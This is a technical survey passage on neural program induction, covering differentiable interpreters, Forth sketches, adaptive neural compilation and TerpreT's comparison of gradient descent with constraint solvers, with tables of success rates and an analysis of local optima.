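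Models trained to multiply had similar failures. One model made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit numbers. It correctly answered 2 × 2, but gave a long string of wrong digits when the researchers put 99 zeros in front of each 2. Another model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers padded in the same way. Random 100-digit numbers almost never begin with 99 zeros, so random tests were unlikely to reveal these errors. Different models failed on different pairs, so averaging several models could remove these errors, but all the models failed on long carries.

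A recursive NPI handles a long carry the same way as a short one. CARRY writes a 1 into the next column of the scratch pad, and the core receives the same digits there whether the carry has crossed one column or a thousand. The 20,181 verification problems cover that situation, so the proof extends to carries of any length. The scratch pad has a row for carries only because people knew that addition needs one.

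### Traces without the names of programs

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained networks on data more detailed than answers alone but less detailed than full traces. Their controller moves over a grid of symbols, reading one cell at a time. The training data record the symbol it should read at each step, what it should write and where it should move next. Unlike NPI traces, they do not include the names or boundaries of subprograms. They also leave out the internal state of the expert, the hand-designed machine that produced the example.

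The controller keeps a state vector h and has three matrices for each symbol x:

- A[x]h gives the next state.
- B[x]h gives a score for each symbol it could write.
- C[x]h gives a score for each move.

It always takes the write and the move with the highest scores. Papazov and colleagues trained it for binary addition on 25 examples with at most three bits per number, and their best models matched the expert at every step on all tests at 5,000 bits. For multiplication, models trained on numbers of up to five digits reached 1,000 digits, in both binary and decimal. The expert takes about 50 million steps to add two 5,000-digit numbers made up only of 9s, and successful decimal models reproduced every step.

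They compare these figures with the Neural GPU's 200,000 training examples, but acknowledge that observed steps are richer supervision than answers. They also note that the Neural GPU multiplies 2,000-bit numbers without error, which exceeds their own limit of 1,000. Their figure of 10,368 parameters for the Neural GPU is too low. Kaiser and Sutskever give about 30,000, and the lower figure matches a count that omits the gates' convolutions.

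The tests at the maximum length consisted of ten random pairs and all pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 999…9 + 111…1. For addition, the repeated-digit pairs do not test long carries. If the two digits add to more than 9, every column starts its own carry. If they add to exactly 9, each column would pass on a carry, but no column starts one. The same holds in binary.

So protection against long-carry errors has to come from the proofs. To get something they could prove correct, Papazov and colleagues first turned the trained networks into finite controllers. One method groups nearby state vectors, as in the automaton extraction of the 1990s, and uses smaller groups whenever two vectors in the same group lead to different actions. The other applies to a version of the model in which every column of the matrices is a softmax distribution. Further training pushes each distribution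 towards a single choice, and the researchers then keep only the largest entry in each column. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote eight proofs that such controllers follow the expert's procedure on inputs of any length. The researchers checked the proofs, and a program verifies the parts that involve finitely many transitions.

These guarantees cover the extracted controllers. They extend to the original networks only under further assumptions, which the researchers support with experiments but do not prove. The grouping method assumes that no further input would change the extracted controller. For decimal multiplication, the controller was still changing after more than 1,800 of the 2,000 inputs used to extract it, and most of those inputs had been designed to cover the expert's procedure. Longer tests cannot settle the matter in general because, as Papazov and colleagues prove, no algorithm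 can take any two such controllers and compute an input length such that, if they agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input.

Success also depended on the training schedule. Of the nine schedules tried for each task, five reached the maximum length on both kinds of test for binary addition, three for binary multiplication, five for decimal addition and two for decimal multiplication. All nine passed the random tests for binary addition, so testing on random numbers again missed some faults. These comparisons used a single data seed. Papazov and colleagues report strong generalisation with three data seeds in separate experiments, but they say their comparisons do not show that their model is more robust across seeds than the Neural GPU. The softmax version failed to fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

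The training examples alone do not determine the right procedure. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that takes the same steps as the 11-state expert on all binary additions of up to three bits, but stops too early on longer ones. Successful models with enough capacity to represent this false solution did not learn it, and the reason is still unknown.

### Who writes the trace

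Traces give gradient descent targets for the intermediate results, and they can divide a long computation into steps that are few enough to check. But someone has to produce them. Cai and colleagues print the code that generated their quicksort traces, and this code is itself quicksort, written in terms of the programs the network was to learn. Papazov and colleagues designed an expert with 108 states for decimal multiplication. Anyone who has such a program can run it directly, without training and verifying a network to imitate it.

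A trained network could still be useful where part of the task is hard to program. In Reed and de Freitas's car task, for example, it is hard to write rules for recognising a car's angle from pixels. Their combined model rotated about 90% of unfamiliar cars to the standard view. However, they concede that it would also be sensible to train a classifier to recognise the angle and have a conventional algorithm plan the rotation. Cai and colleagues' verification method would also not work here, because nobody can test every possible image.

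Answers are much easier to provide than execution traces, and Kurach and colleagues hoped that a network learning from answers alone might solve problems nobody knows how to program. But the Neural GPU shows how incomplete a learned procedure can be even when it passes thousands of tests. Cai and colleagues hoped that future systems would need only partial traces. Other researchers asked people to write part of the program, called a sketch, and used gradient descent to fill the gaps.

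## A differentiable interpreter for Forth and other partly written programs, 2016 to 2017

Programmers often know the outline of a program without knowing every detail. For example, a programmer may know that sorting takes repeated passes over a list, but leave open what to do with each pair of neighbouring items. A program sketch leaves gaps for such details. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes an approach in which the programmer writes the strategy and an automatic synthesiser fills the gaps. The synthesiser searches for code that works on a few test inputs, then looks for an input on which that code fails. If it finds one, it adds that input to the tests and searches again.

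*Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) instead fills the gaps in a sketch by gradient descent. A sketch leaves less to learn than an empty program does, and writing one takes less work than supplying complete execution traces. A gap can also contain a neural network, so a sketch can use inputs that are hard to handle in ordinary code, such as English text. Gaunt and colleagues also allow sketches, by filling in some of a program's blanks before training.

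### Forth and its two stacks

Forth is an old programming language whose commands are called words. Most words act on a data stack. The program "2 3 +" pushes a 2, pushes a 3, and replaces both with 5. A second stack, the return stack, records where to resume after a subroutine ends, and programmers also use it to store values temporarily. The machine that runs Forth programs also has a heap of addressable memory and a program counter that marks the current word. Bošnjak and colleagues chose Forth because this machine is simple enough to make differentiable, while the language still has loops, branches and subroutines.

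A few words are enough to follow the sorting example below:

- DUP copies the top item of the data stack, and DROP removes it.
- SWAP exchanges the top two items.
- >R moves the top item to the return stack, and R> moves it back.
- 1- subtracts one from the top item.

In the differentiable version, each stack is a table with a soft pointer, which is a distribution over the rows. Each number in a row is a distribution over possible values. Reading and writing are weighted averages over all rows, as in the neural Turing machine. A push shifts the pointer up one row and writes there, while a pop reads at the pointer and then shifts it down one row.

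The program counter c is also a distribution, with one weight for each word in the program. At every step the machine runs all the words on the current state S and mixes the results:

S(n+1) = Σᵢ cᵢ · wᵢ(S(n)),

where wᵢ(S) is the state that word i would produce. If c has all its weight on one word and the program has no gaps, this is the same as running ordinary Forth.

When the counter is split between words, the state blurs, because the machine stores the pointer and the rows separately and doesn't record which pointer position goes with which contents. Suppose the pointer is on row 3, which holds a 7, and the counter is 90% on DUP and 10% on DROP. DUP would copy the 7 to row 4 and move the pointer there, while DROP would move the pointer to row 2. After the mixed step, the pointer is 90% on row 4, and row 4 is 90% a 7 and 10% whatever it held before. Row 4 therefore contributes a 7 to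 the top of the stack with a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A real machine that ran DUP nine times out of ten would have that 7 on top 90% of the time. The missing 9% is old content from row 4, which neither word would have left on top.

Arithmetic words mix distributions, but the comparisons < and > first replace each number's distribution with its average. A value equally likely to be 0 or 8 is therefore compared as 4.

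Running every word at every step is slow, so Bošnjak and colleagues shortened the computation in two ways. They computed the combined effect of any sequence of words without branches or jumps in advance. For example, R> SWAP >R exchanges the top items of the two stacks, which takes one step instead of three. For simple if-statements, the machine runs both branches at once and weights the results by the condition.

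### What goes into a gap

A gap has an encoder, which reads part of the machine's state, and a decoder, which turns the result into a change of state. The encoder usually observes a few named stack items and can pass them through the layers of a small neural network. There is also a static encoder, which ignores the state and always gives the same output. The programmer selects one of three decoders:

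- Choose mixes the results of several listed words, with learned weights.
- Permute mixes all the possible orders of the listed items. Three items have six orders.
- Manipulate writes new values directly into the listed places.

Each training example contains only the machine's initial state and the correct final contents of the data stack. The loss compares the stack's contents and the pointer's position with their targets, ignoring rows above the answer.

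### One step of bubble sort

The following sketch performs one pass of bubble sort. D0 is the top of the data stack, D-1 is the item below it, and R0 is the top of the return stack.

```
: BUBBLE
  DUP IF >R
    { observe D0 D-1 -> permute D-1 D0 R0 }
    1- BUBBLE R>
  ELSE DROP THEN ;
```

BUBBLE expects a list on the data stack, with a counter on top that is one less than the list's length. For the list 2, 4, 2, 7, a correctly trained gap leads to these states:

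| After | Data stack (top on the right) | Top of return stack |
|---|---|---|
| DUP IF >R | 2 4 2 7 | 3 |
| the gap | 2 4 7 3 | 2 |
| 1- | 2 4 7 2 | 2 |

The gap compares 7 with the 2 below it, moves the smaller number to the return stack, and brings the counter to the top of the data stack. BUBBLE then calls itself on the list 2, 4, 7 with the counter at 2. When only the 7 is left, the R> commands bring back the other numbers, giving 7, 2, 4, 2. A separate routine, also written by hand, repeats the pass until the list is 7, 4, 2, 2.

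Only two of the six orders are correct, and the gap has to learn which one to use from the two numbers. Early in training, mistakes can also affect the counter. If the gap puts a weight of 0.8 on the correct order and 0.2 on leaving everything in place, the top of the data stack is 3 or 7, and after 1- the counter is 2 or 6. The number of times BUBBLE should still call itself is then uncertain, and so is the position of the program counter. Bošnjak and colleagues report that this sketch, called Permute, did not always produce a list of the right length.

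Their other sketch, Compare, avoids this. The only learned choice is between SWAP and NOP, a word that does nothing. Handwritten code then puts the top number aside and restores the counter. A wrong choice can misplace a number but cannot change how many times the loop runs.

### Sorting and adding

Bošnjak and colleagues trained each sorting sketch on 256 lists of one fixed length and compared it with an ordinary sequence-to-sequence LSTM, which had no sketch. They made the memory contents discrete for testing. These are the accuracies on lists of 64 numbers:

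| Length in training | Permute | Compare | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 7.81% | 20.65% | 15.9% |

Accuracy is based on the number of wrong positions, so a partly sorted list earns partial credit. The test set had only 32 lists because the sketches were slow to run. But sorting a list of 64 numbers takes 63 passes with 63 comparisons each, so a perfect score on all 32 lists required about 127,000 correct decisions, many of them on the same pairs of digits.

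The correct filling is the same for every length, so the sketch could represent the solution at length 4, but training didn't find it. Bošnjak and colleagues blame the length of the computation. Sorting four numbers takes 120 machine states, and training became unstable when gradients had to pass through all of them. After training at length 4, Permute scored only 19.82% on lists of eight numbers, about half the LSTM's score. Compare, which has more structure, reached 49.22%. The researchers say that neither sketch was trivial to train, but they don't give the share of random seeds that succeeded.

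For addition, the handwritten part calls itself to go through the columns from right to left, and stops when no digits remain. The missing part receives two digits and a carry, and must produce a digit and a new carry. In the Choose version, one gap picks the carry from 0 and 1, and another picks the digit from 0 to 9. In the Manipulate version, one gap writes both results into memory.

The Choose sketch scored 100% on adding pairs of 32-digit numbers, even after training on one-digit numbers. The Manipulate sketch scored 99.49% after the same training and 100% after training on numbers with two or four digits. The LSTM learned four-digit addition with 99.8% accuracy but scored 13.3% on 32-digit numbers. Training on 256 four-digit examples was enough for both sketches to add eight-digit numbers without error, while the LSTM still made errors after 16,384 examples. Addition was easier to train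 than sorting because it needs far fewer machine steps for an input of similar length.

The gap for addition has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs. If it is right on all of them, the handwritten loop also handles the long carries on which the Neural GPU failed. The comparison in the sorting sketch has 100 possible pairs of digits. Testing every pair could therefore show that the sketch correctly sorts lists of any length that fits in memory, much as Cai and colleagues verified their recursive networks.

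### Word problems

A third experiment used short arithmetic stories. In one, a florist has 50 roses, sells 15 and picks 21 more, and the question is how many she has now. An LSTM that reads the text in both directions produces a vector for the whole story and one for each number. The sketch places the numbers on the data stack and the vectors on the return stack. Four gaps, all of which read these vectors, then do the following:

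1. Arrange the three numbers.
2. Choose an operation (+, −, × or ÷) for the top two.
3. Decide whether to swap the result with the remaining number.
4. Choose the last operation.

For the florist, the sketch can arrange the numbers as 21, 50, 15, subtract to get 35, leave the order as it is, and add to get 56. The gaps allow 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 combinations. Because every step is differentiable, the error in the answer also trains the LSTM without anyone having to label the stories with equations.

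The system answered 96.0% of questions correctly on a dataset called Common Core. A sequence model trained on equations had reached 95.0%, or 98.5% with additional generated data, and an earlier classifier with hand-designed features had scored 55.5%. The test set has 200 questions, so the system beat the plain sequence model by two questions. The more convincing result is that the sketch matched that model when trained only on final answers. However, the machine can represent only 150 whole numbers and wraps around after the largest, so a calculation whose correct answer is 200 would give 50.

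### What the gaps contain

Whether a person can read a filled gap as code depends on its encoder and decoder. A choose gap with a static encoder always selects the same word, so that word can replace the gap. The gaps in these experiments instead observe the state, and each contains a small network whose weights determine which of the named options it chooses for a given observation.

For sorting and addition, one can still list the network's output for every possible input. A person could look at the table for the Compare sketch and replace the gap with OVER OVER < IF SWAP THEN, the six Forth words that do the same job in the complete program. OVER copies the second item on the stack to the top. The addition table would also be readable, but less helpful for replacing the gap with Forth code, because Manipulate outputs raw values instead of named words. No such table is possible for the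 word problems, because their gaps take learned vectors as input. A person can read only the formula chosen for a particular story, like the Neural Programmer's choices for a particular question.

In the sorting and addition tasks, the handwritten part supplies everything that depends on length, including the loops, the recursion, the stopping condition and the storage of intermediate results. The comparison with the LSTM therefore mostly measures the value of the sketch. Anyone who can write the Compare sketch could also write the six missing words. The approach is more useful for the word problems, where filling the gap requires understanding English. The programmer still limits the answer to 192 formulas, but the model learns the difficult part. *NeuroSketcher* (Emireddy, 2023) describes another use, in which networks fill the holes of candidate sketches to guide a search for a complete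 program.

### Starting from a correct program

Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, started with a complete, correct program and used gradient descent to make it run faster on a particular kind of input. For instance, a program normally finds an item in a linked list by following pointers from the beginning. If every list is stored in order, the program can calculate the item's address directly.

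Bunel and colleagues' machine has registers, a memory and an instruction register, which serves as the program counter. Each line of a program specifies an instruction, two input registers and an output register. The controller stores these four choices in four matrices with one entry per line, so a compiler can translate a program into weights without training. A jump instruction, which moves to another line if a register holds zero, provides loops and branches. They compiled a shortest-path algorithm and programs for the ten tasks of the Neural Random-Access Machine, and the compiled versions solved the tasks exactly.

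An exact translation is a poor starting point for training, because gradients almost vanish when one option has nearly all the weight. The researchers therefore softened the compiled program by giving the other options some weight. In the linked-list example, the right instruction on each line started with a probability of 0.93 and the right registers with 0.96.

The loss penalises wrong memory contents, every step taken before stopping, failure to stop before a time limit, and stopping while the memory is still wrong. Bunel and colleagues ran 100 random seeds for each task. They counted a run as successful if the new program was correct on all test inputs of the same kind and needed fewer steps than the original.

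| Task | Special feature of the inputs | Original steps | Best learned | Best by hand | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an array item | Always the same position | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
| Swap two items | Always the same positions | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| Add 1 to every item | Fixed length, all items equal | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |
| Read a linked-list item | Stored in order | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
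| Add two numbers | None, but the original adds 1 repeatedly | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Sort | Only the beginning may be unsorted | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |

For linked lists, one learned program replaced the loop with a formula. To find item k, it computes 3 + k, subtracts 1 from k, and adds the two results to get the address 2k + 2. This works for any k, but only if the list is stored in order, so the program is less general than the original. Two of its ten lines compute values that are never used. An ordinary compiler would delete them, but gradient descent would have to shift several later lines at once, which small changes to the weights rarely achieve.

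### Programs that exist only in soft form

On the task of adding 1 to every item, the learned program took 16 steps, fewer than half as many as the best program the researchers could write by hand. It saved steps by writing to several memory cells at once, which a real computer of this kind cannot do. If a write is spread evenly over six cells, for example, it replaces one sixth of the content of each. After 13 such writes, every cell holds the new value with probability 1 − (5/6)¹³, or about 0.91. Bunel and colleagues counted the learned program as correct although its confidence in the answer was only about 0.9. The program's speed depends on soft choices, so discretisation would remove the advantage.

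They distinguish this case from programs in which only the jumps are soft. An instruction register that is half on one line and half on another can act as an extra line of code. In their example, one line gives three registers the scores 20, 5 and −20 and selects register 1. The other gives them −20, 5 and 20 and selects register 3. If the instruction register is split evenly between the two lines, the average scores are 0, 5 and 0, and the machine selects register 2 with probability about 0.99. Such a program can still be translated into ordinary code with the same running time, but the code needs more lines than the matrices have. Some of the linked-list programs were of this kind and worked only for the values of k used in training. When all choices were hard, as in every successful run on array access and swapping, each line of weights corresponded to one line of code.

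Bunel and colleagues found that on more complex tasks, gradient descent reached only solutions close to the starting point. They conclude that it explores programs too locally and suggest combining it with other kinds of search.

### Building the outline into the language

A programmer has to write a sketch for each task. Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters*, instead built useful structure into the programming language, so that one outline could serve many tasks on lists. As in the work of Gaunt and colleagues, training fills in the blanks in a program. Feser and colleagues compared several versions of the language and made four recommendations.

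The position of new data in memory should not depend on uncertain choices. Suppose two instructions each have a 50% chance of storing a number in the next free cell, the earlier one a 1 and the later one a 2. The first cell then holds a 1 with probability 0.5, a 2 with probability 0.25, and nothing with probability 0.25, so it mixes the results of different instructions. Reserving a separate cell for every time step prevents this, though some cells may stay empty.

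A program that builds its own loops from jumps must learn exactly where to jump, and a small error changes every later step. Feser and colleagues therefore supplied an if-then-else instruction and ready-made loops. One kind of loop applies an operation to each item in a list, another combines two lists item by item, and a third accumulates a result over a list.

Each instruction should write to its own register so that it cannot overwrite earlier results. The benefit was mixed because some tasks have neat solutions that reuse a register.

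Numbers, memory addresses and true-or-false values should be stored separately. Doing so makes type errors impossible and helped a great deal, whereas adding a penalty for type errors to the loss made no difference.

For each task, the researchers used three different sets of five examples and trained the system 100 times on each set, starting from random weights. A run counted as a success only if the discretised program was correct on all five examples and 25 new ones. The table shows the share of the 300 runs that succeeded on each of three simple tasks.

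| Language | Length of a list | Reverse a list | Sum of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One general loop | 15.7% | 86.3% | 32.7% |
| Specialised loops | 43.7% | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| Specialised loops, types and separate registers | 100% | 48.3% | 91.7% |

Allowing longer programs raised the number of possible programs from about 10⁷ to about 10²⁰. The last version still found the length in 98.7% of runs, but it found the sum in only 38% and the largest item in 2.3%. The effect of types became clearer. With specialised loops alone, the length task succeeded in one run out of 300, and adding separate storage raised this to 96.3%.

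The discretisation gap was very small here. The share of runs that reached zero loss was within one percentage point of the share whose discretised programs passed all the tests. Training mostly failed by not finding a solution at all, rather than by finding one that worked only in soft form. The learned programs can also be printed. This is the central part of one that finds the largest number in a list, with the loop written out in ordinary notation:

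```
result = 0
for item in list:
    if result > item: result = result
    else:             result = item
```

The full program contains four more lines that do nothing. It also relies on the numbers not being negative, because the result starts at 0.

Storing the program as source code also reduced the number of examples needed. On the length task, Feser and colleagues tested a simplified Neural Random-Access Machine, which stores its program in the weights of its controller. With fewer than 50 training examples, it succeeded only when the researchers limited it to the operations needed for the solution.

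Even so, an existing program called λ², which searches discrete programs without gradients, solved ten of the 13 longer tasks, typically in milliseconds. Gradient descent found programs for the three tasks that λ² missed, but for two of them it succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Feser and colleagues therefore thought differentiable languages were most promising for problems that conventional search handles badly, such as those involving images or hints in natural language.

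## Gradient descent tested against constraint solvers, 2016

The search program λ² beat gradient descent on most of the list tasks from Feser and colleagues, but it searched for programs in its own language, so part of the difference may have come from the language. A few months earlier, Gaunt and colleagues at Microsoft Research had compared search methods on identical problems. They designed TerpreT, a language for describing interpreters, whose compiler turns one description into the same learning problem for gradient descent and three other methods. Two of these are constraint solvers, programs that search for discrete values that meet stated logical conditions.

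### One description, four methods

A TerpreT description lists the unknown parts of a program, the intermediate values that arise when it runs, and the rules that connect them. All of these are whole numbers from a fixed range. A small example from Gaunt and colleagues has a tape of five cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A table with the entries R₀₀, R₀₁, R₁₀ and R₁₁ gives the next cell for each combination of the two cells before it, and this table is the unknown program. Suppose the tape starts with 1, 0 and the last cell must be 1. Then:

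- Cell 3 is R₁₀.
- Cell 4 is R₀₀ if cell 3 is 0, and R₀₁ if cell 3 is 1.
- Cell 5 is the entry for cells 3 and 4, and must be 1.

Eight of the 16 possible tables fit this example. For instance, any table with R₁₀ = 1 and R₀₁ = 0 produces the tape 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

The four methods look for such a table in different ways:

- Gradient descent gives each entry a probability of being 1 and adjusts the probabilities.
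- Z3 receives logical conditions such as "if cell 3 is 0, then cell 4 equals R₀₀" and searches for whole numbers that satisfy all of them. It is an SMT solver, short for "satisfiability modulo theories".
- Sketch, the system for completing partly written programs, receives the interpreter as a program with four gaps and an assertion that the last cell is 1.
- Integer linear programming represents every possible value by a number that must be 0 or 1, and turns the rules into linear equations and inequalities.

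Linear programming also has a relaxed form, which allows any number between 0 and 1. This form is easier to solve, but the answer may consist of fractions that don't correspond to any program. Rounding or further search is then needed to find one.

### Passing distributions forward

The gradient method generalises the smoothing that Kurach and colleagues used in the Neural Random-Access Machine, so that it works for any interpreter written in TerpreT. Each unknown entry has softmax weights, and the method computes a distribution for every later value in the order in which the program would run. For an operation, it adds up the probabilities of all input combinations that give the same result. For a condition, it runs every branch and mixes the results:

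P(Y = y) = Σᵢ P(B = i) · P(Y = y in branch i),

where B is the value that decides the branch. The loss is −Σ log P(correct value), summed over all the observed outputs. It reaches zero when the weights settle on a program that explains every example.

Like that machine, the method treats all values as independent, even when one is a copy of another. Suppose R₁₀ is 1 with probability p and the other three entries are 0. Cell 5 is then 1 only if both R₁₀ and its copy in cell 3 are 1. The method gives this a probability of p² instead of the correct p.

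The mistake is harmless here because p² and p are both largest at p = 1. Gaunt and colleagues point out that tracking the joint distribution of several values at once could avoid such mistakes. Tracking all of them would make the result exact, but would amount to trying every program.

### The parity chain

To show how gradient descent can fail, Gaunt and colleagues constructed a problem that a person can solve immediately. K bits, x₀ to x₍K₋₁₎, are arranged in a ring, and x₀ is known to be 0. Each pair of neighbours must have an even sum, which makes the two bits equal, so all the bits must be 0.

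Let pᵢ be the probability that xᵢ is 1. The probability that neighbours i and i + 1 are equal is

(1 − pᵢ)(1 − pᵢ₊₁) + pᵢpᵢ₊₁.

Now take a bit with probability p whose neighbours have probabilities a and c. It appears in two of these terms,

A = (1 − a)(1 − p) + ap and C = (1 − c)(1 − p) + cp.

Training raises log A + log C by changing the score behind p. The slope for that score is

p(1 − p) · [(2a − 1)/A + (2c − 1)/C].

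If the three values are 0, 0.5 and 1, then A and C are both 0.5, and the slope is 0.25 · (−2 + 2) = 0. The left neighbour's pull towards 0 cancels the right neighbour's pull towards 1, so the middle bit does not move. The neighbours do not move either, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1. A softmax never quite reaches these values, but its slopes are already tiny near them.

A chain of 0s can therefore contain "islands" of 1s, with a 0.5 at each boundary, and have zero gradient everywhere. Gaunt and colleagues count at least 2^((K−1)/2) such arrangements and call all of them local optima, meaning points that no small change can improve. But a zero gradient does not prove that a point is a local optimum, and the arrangements with the smallest islands are not local optima.

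In the island 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, the first two terms are 0.5 each, so their product is 0.25. Changing the second and third values to 0.4 and 0.8 turns these terms into 0.6 and 0.44, which raises their product to 0.264. The other two terms stay at 0.5. Smaller steps also raise the product, since lowering the second value by ε and the third by 2ε gives 0.25 + ε² + 4ε³. Such a point is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. Training can stall there for a while and still escape.

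Longer islands are real traps. In 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, the two 1s also share a term. Lowering the first 1 to 0.8 cuts that term from 1 to 0.8 and the product of the three terms involved from 0.25 to about 0.21. For a small step ε, the loss is proportional to ε and the gain to ε², so the loss is always larger. Even if every run of 0s or 1s must have at least two members, each bit added to a long chain multiplies the number of arrangements by about 1.47, so the number of traps does grow exponentially.

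The traps come from the approximation in the loss. The pairs are all equal only if every bit is 0, which has probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₍K₋₁₎). Training on this probability would push every bit towards 0 from any starting point, and push hardest on the bits that are most wrong. The method instead scores each pair separately, so an island scores nearly as well as the right answer because the pairs inside it are equal. For a real program, computing the exact probability would require summing over all possible programs.

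Gaunt and colleagues measured how often training reached the solution. They ran the untuned version from 100 random starts for each length. For the tuned version, they added gradient clipping, gradient noise and an entropy bonus, drew 100 random combinations of settings, and ran each one ten times.

| Length of chain | Untuned | Tuned, best settings | Tuned, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
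| 8 | 53% | 100% | 42% |
| 16 | 14% | 100% | 21% |
| 32 | 0% | 70% | 4% |
| 64 | 0% | 80% | 1% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 80% at length 64 comes from one lucky combination of settings. With those settings, the random start hardly mattered, and the successful runs followed almost the same path. On the shortest chains, an average combination of settings did worse than no tuning. The other three methods solve the problem easily. A solver can start at x₀ and work out that x₁ is 0, then that x₂ is 0, and so on around the ring.

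### Twelve tasks

The main comparison has twelve tasks, three for each of four kinds of machine:

- A Turing machine with a circular tape of five cells must invert every bit, insert a 0 at the front, or subtract 1 from a binary number. Its program is a table that gives the symbol to write, the move and the next state.
- A circuit of AND, OR, XOR, NOT and COPY gates must swap two bits if a third bit is 1, add two bits and a carry (a "full adder"), or add two two-bit numbers.
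- A "basic block" machine must fetch an item from an array, subtract 1 from every item, or find item k of a linked list. Each block executes one instruction, tests a register, and jumps to one of two blocks.
- An "assembly" machine has the same three tasks, but executes its lines in order and jumps only at a jump instruction.

The basic block design is based on the observation that the Neural Random-Access Machine usually used one circuit for its first step and then repeated another until it stopped. In ordinary code, this pattern would be some setup followed by a loop.

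Every method received the same description and the same 5 to 16 examples for each task. Each solver had one run of up to four hours, without task-specific tuning. Gradient descent had 20 random starts without tuning, then 2,400 more, 20 for each of 120 combinations of settings. The linked-list tasks had fewer runs because they were so slow. The table gives the share of successful starts for gradient descent and the time in seconds for the other methods. A dash means the method found no solution.

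| Task | Possible programs (nearest power of ten) | Gradient, untuned | Gradient, best settings | Integer programming | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert | 10⁴ | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing machine: insert 0 | 10⁹ | 60% | 100% | 17 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Turing machine: subtract 1 | 10⁹ | 5% | 25% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: controlled swap | 10¹⁰ | – | – | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
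| Circuit: full adder | 10¹³ | – | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Circuit: two-bit adder | 10²² | – | – | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
| Basic block: array item | 10¹⁴ | 15% | 50% | 98 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Basic block: subtract 1 | 10¹⁹ | – | 5% | – | – | 559 |
| Basic block: linked list | 10³³ | – | – | – | – | 5,493 |
| Assembly: array item | 10¹³ | 20% | 90% | 3.6 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Assembly: subtract 1 | 10²⁰ | – | – | – | – | 69 |
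| Assembly: linked list | 10²⁹ | – | – | – | – | 17 |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks. Z3 and integer programming solved the same eight, and gradient descent solved six in at least one run. Gaunt and colleagues explain in a shorter account of the work that Sketch does extra processing first, which slows it down on small tasks but lets it finish the large ones.

The percentages make gradient descent look better than it was. It learned to subtract 1 with basic blocks, a task on which Z3 and integer programming ran out of time, but in only one of 2,400 runs. At the measured speed of 812 seconds per 1,000 passes through the examples, all 2,400 runs would take about 45 days on a single machine, while Sketch needed just over nine minutes.

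Gradient descent found an array program among about 10¹⁴ candidates but at first failed to find the controlled swap, a circuit of only four gates, among 10¹⁰, so the number of possible programs does not explain where it failed. Some of the circuit runs were still improving when they ended, so Gaunt and colleagues repeated the whole search with five times as many passes. One run in 2,400 then found the controlled swap, and three in 2,400 found the full adder. Z3 had solved each of these in under two seconds.

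The design of the machine also affected the solvers. The basic block and assembly machines can express the same programs, but Sketch took about 330 times as long to find the linked-list program on the basic block machine as on the assembly machine, which favours straight runs of code with few jumps.

No method solved a thirteenth task, merging two sorted lists in assembly code, even in 40 hours. The task allows about 10¹⁰³ programs, and the shortest solution takes 69 steps.

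### When spare parts help

The circuit failures led to the study's most unexpected result. Gaunt and colleagues examined the small task of building a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Two wires and two gates, an AND followed by a NOT, are enough. Each gate has one choice among five operations and three choices between the two wires, which gives seven adjustable quantities per gate and 14 for the circuit. Only one setting is correct. In one of the traps where gradient descent got stuck, the input to the first gate was split equally between the two wires.

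With these minimal resources, 36% of 100 random starts reached the solution. With a third gate and a third wire, 60% did. The larger problem has 30 adjustable quantities and several correct settings. Its loss curves also showed more plateaus, where training paused and then continued. Gaunt and colleagues took the plateaus as a sign of saddle points and related them to a hypothesis that extra dimensions turn local minima into saddle points in ordinary neural networks. A point with no way down in 14 directions may have one in the other 16. They trained with RMSProp, which adapts its step size and crosses plateaus well.

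With the full adder, too, more runs succeeded as the researchers added gates and wires beyond the minimum of five gates and four wires, and the expected time to a solution did not clearly increase. Constraint solvers usually take longer on larger problems. Gradient descent found circuits with superfluous gates, which one can delete afterwards without changing the output. Training with extra gates is useful when nobody knows in advance how large the solution must be, and the logic gate networks of the 2020s also train with plenty of gates.

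Allowing a larger program does not always help gradient descent, however. When Feser and colleagues allowed longer programs in their list language, gradient descent succeeded less often, although they also changed the range of numbers. An extra gate in a circuit can go unused, while an extra instruction inside a loop runs again for every item and can disturb what the other instructions compute.

The finding also casts some doubt on the twelve-task comparison, because every task allowed only the minimum number of gates, registers and lines needed for a solution. This suits solvers and is probably close to the worst case for gradient descent. The gap on circuits is so large that more generous settings would be very unlikely to have reversed it, but the reported success rates may understate how well gradient descent can do.

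### The puzzle of the Neural Random-Access Machine

Kurach and colleagues had reported low training errors on linked lists and merging, two tasks that gradient descent could not solve in TerpreT. Gaunt and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference but call both speculation.

One possible reason is redundancy. The Neural Random-Access Machine runs all its modules at every step, so it can develop several partial solutions at once in different parts of memory, whereas the TerpreT machines execute one instruction at a time. The other possible reason is the neural controller, which can select a different operation at every step and is therefore less constrained than a program with a few fixed lines. Neural networks also tend to predict averages early in training and respond to details of the input later. A controller that does this would begin by repeating the same circuit at every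 step, which is already close to a loop.

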